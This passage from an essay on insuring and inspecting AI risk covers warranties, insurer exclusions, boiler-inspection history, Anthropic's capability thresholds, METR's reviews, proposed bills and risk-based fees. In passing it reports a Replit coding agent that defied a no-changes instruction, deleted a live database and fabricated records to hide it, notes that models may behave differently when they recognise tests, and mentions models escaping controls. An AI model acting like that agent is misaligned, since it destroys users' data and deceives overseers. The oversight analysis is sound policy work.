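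The signal fails if the promised payment is too small. With a payment of $200,000, the maker of the bad system would expect to pay out $20,000 a year and earn $50,000, so it would offer the warranty too. In this example the payment has to exceed $500,000. The signal also fails if the company is judgment-proof. A start-up with $300,000 could promise $1m but lose no more than $300,000. Its expected cost would be $30,000, so it would still profit from offering the warranty.

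An insurer can make a start-up's warranty believable by agreeing to pay the claims. But a warranty signals quality because it costs more to offer on a less reliable product, and an insurer that charged every seller the same premium would remove that difference. The insurer therefore has to test each product and price its risk, so buyers rely on the insurer's judgment as much as on the seller's confidence.

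### A guarantee against model drift

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 through a product called aiSure. According to Leung and colleagues, aiSure was mainly meant to cover model drift, in which the data a model receives gradually diverge from its training data and its accuracy falls unnoticed. For example, a model trained on last year's card fraud may miss this year's scams. Munich Re now also covers losses from bias, privacy violations, harmful content and hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that both developers and the businesses that use their models can buy the cover.

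The final wording of such policies is rarely public, but an invented example shows how a guarantee against drift could work. A company sells an AI system that inspects factory parts, and promises that the system will misjudge no more than 2% of them in any month. An insurer agrees to pay the customer $100,000 for each month in which the error rate exceeds 2%, up to $600,000 a year.

Before setting a price, the insurer runs the system on 40 months of factory records that the developer did not use for training. The system misses the 2% standard in two of those months, or 5% of the time. The insurer expects to pay $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, and charges $90,000 to cover its costs and the uncertainty. A system that missed the standard in ten months would have expected payouts of about $300,000 a year, so its maker would pay far more for the same guarantee.

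The contract would need exclusions as well as a limit, because if the factory installed new cameras or started making a different part, the insurer would be covering a use it had never tested. The customer and the insurer would also have to agree on who checks a sample of parts by hand each month. The payout would depend on that check rather than on the customer's actual loss, which makes the trigger parametric and creates basis risk. The customer would receive $100,000 for a bad month whether the faulty parts did no harm or caused a recall.

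The test also leaves the monthly risk very uncertain, since two failures in 40 months are consistent with a true risk anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. Past records are an imperfect guide to next year because the factory can drift, so an insurer would want to repeat the test regularly.

### Insuring AI agents

AI agents are harder to test because they take many kinds of action and have no single error rate. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers start with an expected loss based on test results and records of how a customer uses the agent. The insurer would then adjust the price for safeguards and the customer's line of business, and add a charge for the risk that many customers claim at once. Testers would regularly attack the agent to find weaknesses, since an annual questionnaire would soon be out of date.

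Their examples of failures include an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. A coding agent from the software company Replit ignored an instruction to make no changes, deleted a live database and created about 4,000 false records to hide it. Insurance suits accidents like these because each one affects a single business, costs a limited amount and has a traceable cause.

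A single defect in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies exclude losses caused by the supplier of the underlying model, at least for now. A business would then be covered if it set up its agent badly, but not if the model went wrong for everyone. The exclusion only works if the business keeps logs that show which of the two happened.

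Contracts also have to define what counts as a single event. Suppose a faulty update causes losses of $50,000 for each of 1,000 customers, and the software company's policy pays up to $10m per event. If the update counts as one event, the insurer pays $10m. If each customer's loss counts as a separate event, it pays $50m. This definition matters more for AI than for most products, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way.

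### The general-liability exclusions of January 2026

Few AI losses fall under policies written for AI. In March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older kinds of policy that neither include nor exclude it, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers call this silent coverage and have not charged for it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. General liability is the basic policy that covers businesses when they injure people or damage property. One exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Another, CG 35 08, is for injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work (Carrier Management, 2026).

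Insurers fear that a single AI mistake could lead to thousands of identical claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole defective batch before anyone noticed. The new exclusion may not apply even in that case, because ISO defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", and lawyers could argue for years about whether a decision to pass a part is a response.

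Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, according to the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more careful approach (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by selling cover, so Doyle has an interest in keeping more of it available, but businesses would also benefit from knowing whether they are covered.

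### What insurers' filings show

In September 2026 Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published a study of the policy documents that insurers file with American regulators. Hinton's account of the study divides insurers into those that exclude AI, those that cover it, and a third group, the largest, that has taken no position. RAND identified the third group by elimination. An insurer can belong to different groups for different types of policy.

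ISO's forms appear in over 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the new exclusions, so they may be widespread or rare. The insurer Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion, which applies to a company's use of AI, its staff training and its public statements about AI. If investors sued an executive for exaggerating what the company's AI could do, a policy with this exclusion would not pay.

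A business whose insurer hasn't said whether it covers AI may still be covered, but may have to go to court to get its claim paid. That uncertainty also weakens the incentive to take care, because an insurer that hasn't decided whether it covers AI has no reason to ask about a customer's safeguards or to charge less for good ones.

RAND also found that lawsuits and reported harms involve different problems. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI in one database, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Of 713 incidents in another database, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. None of these problems resembles the underperformance that a warranty covers. RAND warns that insurers could face mass claims even without a technical fault, because a single court ruling could make a common practice unlawful for many companies at once.

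### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues checked 55 ways AI can cause losses against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 offer cover for AI, six are older types of policy and six are exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether the product covered the threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear or had no public position on it.

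They found that insurers are specialising. Their findings and Hinton's account give a rough picture of the market:

| Insurer | Main emphasis of its AI cover |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Poor performance and drift |
| Armilla | Hallucinations and wider AI liability |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, rights to training data, breaches of the EU's AI law |
| Coalition | Deepfake fraud and failures of computer security |
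| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |

Leung and colleagues' map records what insurers advertise. If a product page mentions hallucinations, they count that threat as covered, even if the contract's conditions would rule out most claims. They therefore treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

They also identify three problems that ordinary insurance does not solve. The first is an agent that can read private data, receive material from strangers and send messages out. Attackers can exploit that combination so reliably that the owner needs to change the design before looking for insurance. The second is deliberate exaggeration of a product's AI, which insurers exclude because they don't cover intentional wrongdoing. The third, and the only new one, is that many businesses depend on the same few models. Insurance works by pooling losses that happen independently,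 but a fault in a shared model can cause losses at many businesses at once.

### Whether the market will grow out of the problem

Allen thinks insurers are already regulating AI, but "by withdrawal" instead of by setting standards that businesses could meet. Allen cites a 2025 assessment in which the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, tested generative AI against nine traditional conditions for insurability. Generative AI failed three and came under strain on five more. The worst failure was a lack of information, since insurers can't see which models their customers use or what they use them for.

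Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American law professors, expect these concerns to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they point out that policies that do not mention AI already cover much AI liability. They predict that specialised cover will grow as cyber insurance did, which started tiny and became a $16.6bn business in the United States.

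They are probably right about everyday accidents. Customers want this cover, and in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The comparison with cyber insurance is less reassuring about catastrophes, because cyber insurers limit what they owe after a very large attack and the market for cyber catastrophe bonds is still small.

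Trout and colleagues estimate that insurers could offer individual businesses AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they share data and agree on standards. They expect a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. For larger losses, they would rely on developers' mutual insurers, bonds and governments. The estimate comes from people who know the market well, many of whom work for insurers and brokers.

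### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies publish before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026)). Its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026)). One insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the money or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)).

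Companies list every serious danger in these documents, partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding one. The warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence about Anthropic's insurance, since the company knows what it has been able to buy.

The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities and a $1.5bn copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement concerned pirated books that Anthropic used in training. It is 30 times the size of a $50m policy, although it involved no accident.

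An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Like a warranty, it costs more to a company whose product causes more trouble, so in ordinary disputes an uncapped indemnity is a strong signal that the product causes little. In a catastrophe, though, the company can pay no more than it owns. Indemnities could also leave less money for victims who aren't customers. Suppose the example developer's victims claimed $500bn, its customers claimed another $100bn under indemnities, and a bankruptcy court divided the developer's $50bn in proportion to the claims. The victims would receive about $42bn instead of $50bn.

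### Customers and strangers

Most victims of a catastrophe would never have dealt with the developer, so they could not have asked for a warranty as customers can. Liability policies do pay third parties, but only up to a limit that the developer chose to suit its own needs.

Some catastrophes would not breach a warranty. If a criminal used a model to help make a biological weapon, the model might still have met every promised standard of accuracy. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, and that insurance can't replace law enforcement.

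Suppose the example developer bought a $50m policy that would pay in full after the $500bn catastrophe. The expected claim is $0.5m a year, or 1% of $50m. The precaution would halve that, so an insurer that verified the precaution and passed on the whole benefit would cut the premium by only about $0.25m a year. The precaution costs 8,000 times as much. Even with $30bn of cover, roughly the most that private insurers might manage, the precaution would save the developer only $400m a year in total, including its reduced liability.

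A $50m policy would also do little to make this developer prevent smaller accidents, since it can already pay $50m itself. Insurance can give a start-up a stronger incentive. Suppose a start-up has $1m in assets and a 2% yearly chance of causing $20m of harm, and a safeguard costing $100,000 a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the start-up only about $10,000 a year, because it can't lose more than its $1m. If its customers insist on $20m of cover and the insurer charges the expected loss, the safeguard reduces the premium from $400,000 to $200,000, so the start-up has good reason to adopt it.

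### Whether small claims prepare insurers for large ones

Supporters of AI insurance can reply that the small policies are a necessary first step. Someone has to develop the tests, contract terms and incident records that a larger scheme would need, and customers will pay for that work now. Insurers also have more reason to be careful than many independent testers, because they lose money if they approve a dangerous product. More than 500 firms in the UK sell some kind of AI assurance, but Trout and colleagues note that few if any hold certificates from the national accreditation service.

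Two precedents from other industries are encouraging. In 1894 American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Insurers came to use its mark of approval to decide whether to cover a product, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into law. The Closed Claims Project gathered insurers' records of malpractice claims against anaesthetists and used them to find safer methods. Deaths from anaesthesia fell sharply, and anaesthetists found it easier to get insurance.

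In both cases, small and large accidents had much the same causes. Faulty wiring can burn a chair or a whole building. Some AI risks also share causes, since stolen passwords and excessive permissions can lead to a deleted database or an attack on a power grid. Insurers who made their customers fix those weaknesses would reduce both dangers. But a test of whether a chatbot invents refund policies does not measure whether the model can help design a virus.

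Claims data would also be a poor basis for pricing a catastrophe. Suppose insurers knew exactly how often AI losses exceed $10m. A $500bn loss is 50,000 times larger, or between 15 and 16 doublings. If the chance of exceeding a given loss halves with each doubling, a $500bn loss is 50,000 times rarer than a $10m one. If the chance falls by 60% instead, it is about 1.6 million times rarer. A difference that insurers could barely detect among small claims would therefore change the price of catastrophe cover more than thirtyfold.

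The records would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months. After three years, or nine doublings, the oldest claims would involve agents that could complete tasks only about one five-hundredth as long as today's agents can. They propose relying on fresh tests instead of old claims. This makes sense for common failures, because insurers can soon see whether the tests predicted them, but insurers can't check a test this way for a catastrophe that has never happened.

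The reply is therefore right about institutions but mostly wrong about prices. Trained auditors, shared incident reports, reliable logs and clear contract terms would all help a larger scheme. Tests for catastrophic abilities would need separate funding, because an insurer that expects to lose $0.5m a year on a $50m policy can't justify spending much more than that to investigate the danger.

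## Inspections triggered by warning signs: steam boilers and frontier AI

Under an inspection trigger, a warning sign leads to an inspection instead of a payment, and the firm may have to stop work until the inspector is satisfied. Small insurance claims are little help in estimating the odds of an AI catastrophe, but an inspector can notice a missing safeguard without knowing those odds. American insurers built a business on this idea in the nineteenth century, when steam boilers were exploding in factories and on riverboats.

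### What a boiler inspector looked for

In March 1854 a boiler exploded at a railway-car works in Hartford, Connecticut, and killed 21 people. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had used federal money to burst boilers on purpose, and had found ordinary causes such as excess pressure, low water and weak metal. Many people still thought boiler explosions were mysterious or acts of God.

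Those causes gave an inspector something to measure. The first national American boiler code, of 1914, set the highest safe pressure with a formula:

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F).

S is the strength of the metal, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the riveted joint as a share of the plate's, R is the boiler's radius, and F is a safety factor, usually 5. A boiler with a radius of 30 inches, half-inch steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and joints 80% as strong as the plate can run at up to about 147 pounds per square inch. If rust has thinned the plate to 0.35 inches, the limit falls to about 103, and the inspector can order the owner to lower the pressure or replace the plate.

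An inspector could also fill a cold boiler with water and raise the pressure above the boiler's normal working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak rather than explode.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, following the example of mill owners in Manchester, England, who had set up an inspection association in the 1850s. For much of its history it spent more on inspecting boilers than on paying claims. This could be profitable because inspections reduced the number of claims. In a hypothetical case where one boiler in 100 explodes each year and each explosion costs the insurer $5,000, the expected annual loss is $50 per boiler. A yearly inspection that costs $20 and halves the risk would save the insurer $25 in claims, for a net gain of $5.

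Boiler policies also came to include an unusual clause that lets the insurer's representative suspend cover as soon as they find a dangerous condition. The owner then has to repair the boiler or run it uninsured. Where the law requires a certificate to operate a boiler, one that fails inspection may have to shut down.

### Codes, steel and the fall in deaths

Inspections at fixed intervals can miss faults that arise between them. The steamboat Sultana passed a federal inspection about two weeks before it exploded. Days before the explosion, a mechanic patched a leaking boiler with a plate thinner than the original. A mandatory inspection after any major repair might have caught the patch.

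In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack inside an overlapping riveted joint, where an inspector could not see it. Massachusetts set up a board in 1907 to write boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with its national code, which required a stronger type of joint on larger boilers. States and cities gradually wrote the code into law, and many let insurers' inspectors carry out the required checks.

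By Hartford's count, boiler explosions killed about 260 Americans in 1880 and nearly 400 in 1905. Steam power in American factories grew about fivefold over that period, so deaths per unit of power fell by roughly 70%. In the 1990s, accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed only about a dozen Americans a year.

Most of the first decline came before the state codes, so insurers or better materials probably contributed more to it than the codes did. The effects of insurance and materials are hard to separate because steel replaced iron in boilers during the same years in which insurance spread. Insurers reported fewer explosions among the boilers they inspected, but they could refuse the worst boilers, and careful owners were more likely to want inspections. Britain had the same steel and more widespread inspection, and boiler explosions there killed only a few dozen people a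 year around 1900. Its boilers also differed in number and design, so this rough comparison suggests that inspection helped but doesn't show how much.

The codes probably mattered more after 1915, because they reached owners who would never have bought insurance and banned designs whose faults an inspector could not see. Welding, automatic controls and the move to electric motors helped too. Insurers still deserve some credit for the codes, because their engineers had spent decades recording why boilers failed.

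### What a capability threshold requires

For frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, the usual warning sign is a model reaching a capability threshold. A developer tests a model on a dangerous skill, such as helping to make a biological weapon. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add protections, such as stronger security for the weights or filters that block dangerous requests, before releasing it. Some policies also apply when the developer can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, which is why Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

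Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and progress must seem likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

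On 9 November 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had seen in current ones. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned where the company's research is heading, not a single model.

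Counting expectations allows the trigger to be met sooner. The pandemic bonds paid late because deaths had to accumulate first, and benchmarks also lag because scores rise only after the research behind the improvement has been done. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its filings. In the October version, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in the 2 November version it added that this had already happened. However, outsiders can't check forecasts. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't identify the future models or say how much faster Anthropic expects progress to become.

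Anthropic keeps working after it crosses the threshold, but its policy then calls for recording critical development activity, using AI to watch for security threats from staff and AI systems, testing models more systematically for dangerous behaviour, and publishing risk reports that outsiders review. The policy also includes tougher recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided when it had crossed it and chose the consequences, while a boiler owner controlled none of these.

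### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has acted as an outside inspector of Anthropic's reports. It reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) objected in particular to a staff survey, which had a small sample and provided little information about the overall risk.

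The August report's public version put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two, but the private version said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

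METR also spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Cotra (2026) argues from these findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

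The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times |
| Same score under other assumptions about the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Staff's own estimate of how much faster they work | About 12 times |

The last figure measures something different. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally. If the computing power stays the same, work that goes four times as fast only doubles the rate of discovery, because

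speed-up in discoveries = √(speed-up in labour).

Doubling the pace of overall progress might require discoveries to come two to three times as fast, and so labour to work four to nine times as fast. A threshold based on staff productivity would therefore be crossed much earlier than one based on benchmarks.

Hurricane Melissa's air pressure was clearly low enough for Jamaica's bond to pay in full. A threshold of two is much harder to apply when reasonable estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9. An uncertain result is a good reason for an inspection, since an unnecessary inspection costs far less than an unnecessary $500m payout, but it is a weaker reason for an automatic halt.

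Readers also cannot fully check METR's conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies go faster. That is a serious concern for the public version, since a report that speeds up every developer would defeat its purpose, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from a government inspector with a duty of secrecy.

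### Who would order the check

Three bills put forward in Congress by early December 2026, none of which is law, would move such decisions from the company to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposal in November.

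| Proposal | What starts the check | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Refuse approval, without which the developer cannot release it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft in the House) | Government evaluators work inside the company and can look at any time | Block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
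| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The regulator's evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Block dangerous models |
| Amodei's proposal | Required risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the company | Block risky training and make developers wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |

The MONITOR Act has the clearest trigger, because everyone can tell when a company releases a model. But release comes too late for some dangers. A developer may use a model internally for months to build its successor, and in that time the model could escape its controls or someone could steal it. Brinsa makes a similar point about outsiders who follow only product launches.

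Evaluators who work inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could see such a model much earlier. They could also notice a change made between formal tests, like the patch on the Sultana's boiler. But they would need clear authority to act on what they saw. Most of the bill's measures also would not start for 18 months, and at the recent pace of AI development, a developer might release several new models before then.

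*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines both approaches and adds a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The delay would give evaluators time to work even if no test had failed. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Evaluators have already begun work inside Anthropic on a voluntary basis. Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

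Resident evaluators could watch for warning signs while the regulator also requires approval both for release and for extensive internal use. Approval for internal use matters most for the threshold Anthropic says it has met, because AI speeds up research inside the company whether or not customers use the model.

### Cost and delay

Inspections take researchers' time, and a halt can leave expensive computers idle while rivals catch up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training a new model to improve its safeguards against model theft. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue.

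That case shows that a leading developer can survive a month's delay, but not that companies will choose enough delay on their own. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would accept evaluators even if no other developer did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A legal requirement would address that concern for American companies, because their domestic rivals would face the same inspections. It would not bind developers abroad, who would gain more ground during a long halt than during a short inspection. Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by starting their checks during training and halting work only for faults that the developer could not fix while work continued.

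A fixed inspection cost might burden smaller companies more. A rule that applied only above a capability threshold would spare most of them, but a small company with a very dangerous model should still be inspected.

### Capture

An inspected industry may gain too much influence over its inspectors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, asked whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A market leader could benefit from rules that its rivals found harder to meet. Amodei's November proposal was also received coolly outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

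The terms of voluntary reviews give some support to this worry. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the company never uses its veto.

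Amodei's motives matter less if someone else controls the inspections. A law could give inspectors access that the company can't withdraw, pay them from a levy on all developers and bar them from working for a developer soon afterwards. It could also give Congress access to evidence that isn't public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence.

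Boiler insurers had another reason not to be lenient, because they paid if a boiler they had approved exploded. Nuclear inspections likewise worked better once a mutual insurer used them to set premiums. A government evaluator who wrongly approves an AI model loses no money. An insurer that had to cover part of the damage would be more careful, but its possible loss would be tiny compared with a $500bn catastrophe. Government inspectors and insurers could check each other's work, though this would duplicate some of it.

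### Weak tests

A test is a poor trigger for inspection if a dangerous model can pass it. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the best task-based tests of automated research in Anthropic's August report had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to detect further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Models also often identify a situation as a possible test, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

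Supporters of inspection can reply that weak tests call for more than one trigger. A near miss, an unexplained jump in performance or an unusually large training run could start an inspection, and inspectors could treat a saturated test as a reason to look further rather than as a pass. This would catch more of the dangerous models but also produce more false alarms.

Inspectors can also check safeguards directly. According to the same blog post, Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous requests, part of its protection against chemical and biological misuse. An inspector could find a missing filter without having to predict the model's behaviour. Checking logs, passwords and access to model weights is similarly direct, much like measuring a boiler plate. These checks are less useful if the danger lies in the model's own aims, which may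 be as hard to see as the crack in the Brockton boiler.

### What a halt would be worth to the example developer

Suppose an inspector checks whether the example developer has taken its $2bn precaution, and a failed inspection leads to a halt that costs it $10bn. If a developer that has taken the precaution always passes, skipping it saves $2bn but risks the $10bn. The precaution pays when

chance of being caught × $10bn > $2bn,

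which means when the yearly chance of being caught without it exceeds 20%. Adding the $0.25bn that the precaution saves in expected liability lowers the figure to 17.5%.

The calculation doesn't use the $500bn, because the halt costs the developer $10bn whether the catastrophe would cost $500bn or kill everyone. The developer loses that money while it still has a business to protect. It can afford the loss, so it no longer matters that it couldn't pay for the larger harm. The regulator still needs some reason to believe the precaution is worth $2bn, but it doesn't need a precise price for the catastrophe.

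The chance of being caught depends on both the warning sign and the inspector. If a warning sign has a 50% chance of starting an inspection each year and the inspector has a 40% chance of finding the missing precaution, the developer faces a 20% chance of a halt. If the warning sign has only a 25% chance of starting an inspection, the chance of a halt falls to 10% and the developer skips the precaution. A yearly inspection would not depend on warning signs, which would be used only to start extra checks.

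False alarms also weaken the incentive, because a developer gains less from being careful if it may have to halt anyway. Leaving liability aside, the precaution pays only if it lowers the chance of a halt by more than 20 percentage points:

| Yearly chance of a halt without the precaution | Chance with it | Saving from the precaution | Worth $2bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | $1.5bn | No |
| 25% | 0% | $2.5bn | Yes |
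| 40% | 25% | $1.5bn | No |
| 40% | 5% | $3.5bn | Yes |

A harsh inspector who can't tell careful developers from careless ones therefore does less good than a milder one who can. False alarms also cost society money. The precaution's net benefit is $0.5bn a year, and a 5% chance of needlessly halting a careful developer would cancel it if the whole $10bn were a loss to society. Society's loss would be smaller if customers could switch to a rival.

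The developer must also believe that the government would order the halt. If it thinks officials would back down half the time because hospitals and banks depend on its models, the chance of being caught has to be 40% instead of 20% to deter it. Officials could make the threat more believable by limiting it to new training or wider release and leaving existing services running, but the restriction would still have to be severe enough to deter the developer.

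All these figures are for an inspector who knows which precaution to look for. Boiler inspectors learned that from experiments and thousands of explosions. For AI catastrophes, regulators could begin with imagined disasters, which Carpenter and colleagues argue would prompt people to think of countermeasures that developers could adopt now. If thieves stole a model's weights in one scenario, for example, inspectors could check everywhere someone might copy them. Inspectors would still miss a cause that nobody had imagined, and a developer that had passed every check would have no further reason to look for it.

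## Charging developers for harm that no one could repay

Unlike inspections, a charge based on risk would give developers a reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of, because anything that lowered the risk would lower the charge. If the harm would be too great for anyone to repay, the government has to collect the charge before the harm happens. Some proposals would collect it through a regular fee, and others through very large damages after a near miss.

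### A compulsory indemnity from the government

Under Trout's 2024 proposal, developers would pay the government a fee for each training run above a set level of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In return, the government would take over their liability for disasters. Trout accepts that a government can't compensate anyone after human extinction. For that risk, the fee is purely a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm an activity imposes on others.

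The fee would equal the expected loss. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the cost of each disaster. The probability of each would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who know things about their models that officials don't. Trout thinks a survey would be cheaper than inspections, and a developer could reveal how dangerous its work was without revealing its methods.

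Nobody can check such answers against the facts, so Trout would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

### How the scoring rule works

Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

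score = ln(share who gave the answer / share predicted to give it),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group expected. Suppose 100 experts estimate the example developer's yearly chance of causing a $500bn disaster:

| Answer | Share who gave it | Share predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 50% | ln(0.8) = −0.22 |
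| 1% | 30% | 20% | ln(1.5) = 0.41 |
| 2% | 20% | 20% | ln(1) = 0 |
| 3% | 10% | 10% | ln(1) = 0 |

The average answer is 1%, so the fee is $5bn.

The rule rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert whose test results point to 1% will suspect that other experts have seen similar results. Experts who have seen nothing worrying lack that clue, so they will predict fewer answers of 1%. The first expert should therefore expect 1% to be more common than the group predicts. The same reasoning applies to an expert who believes the answer is 0%, so both expect to score best by telling the truth, as long as they think the others will too.

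The government can also pay the experts straight away. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a reward due after a global catastrophe would not motivate anyone.

### Experts with a stake in the answer

Weaver and Prelec tested whether the rule works on people who can earn money by lying. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. People who earned 10 cents for every item they recognised claimed to know 42% of the invented ones. Others were offered the same 10 cents, plus $25 if their truth scores were in the top third, and they claimed to know 14%.

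However, Weaver and Prelec had deliberately made honesty more profitable. Claiming to recognise everything would have earned a typical participant another $4.17, while the chance of the $25 prize was worth $8.33. A developer has far more to gain by lying. If the example developer is one of the 100 respondents and answers 0% instead of 1%, the average falls by 0.01 percentage points and the developer's fee falls by $50m. The lie lowers its score by about 0.63 points, so each point would have to be worth roughly $80m for honesty to be more profitable. At that rate, an academic who answered 0% in good faith would lose about $18m, so the government would have to apply such stakes only to developers.

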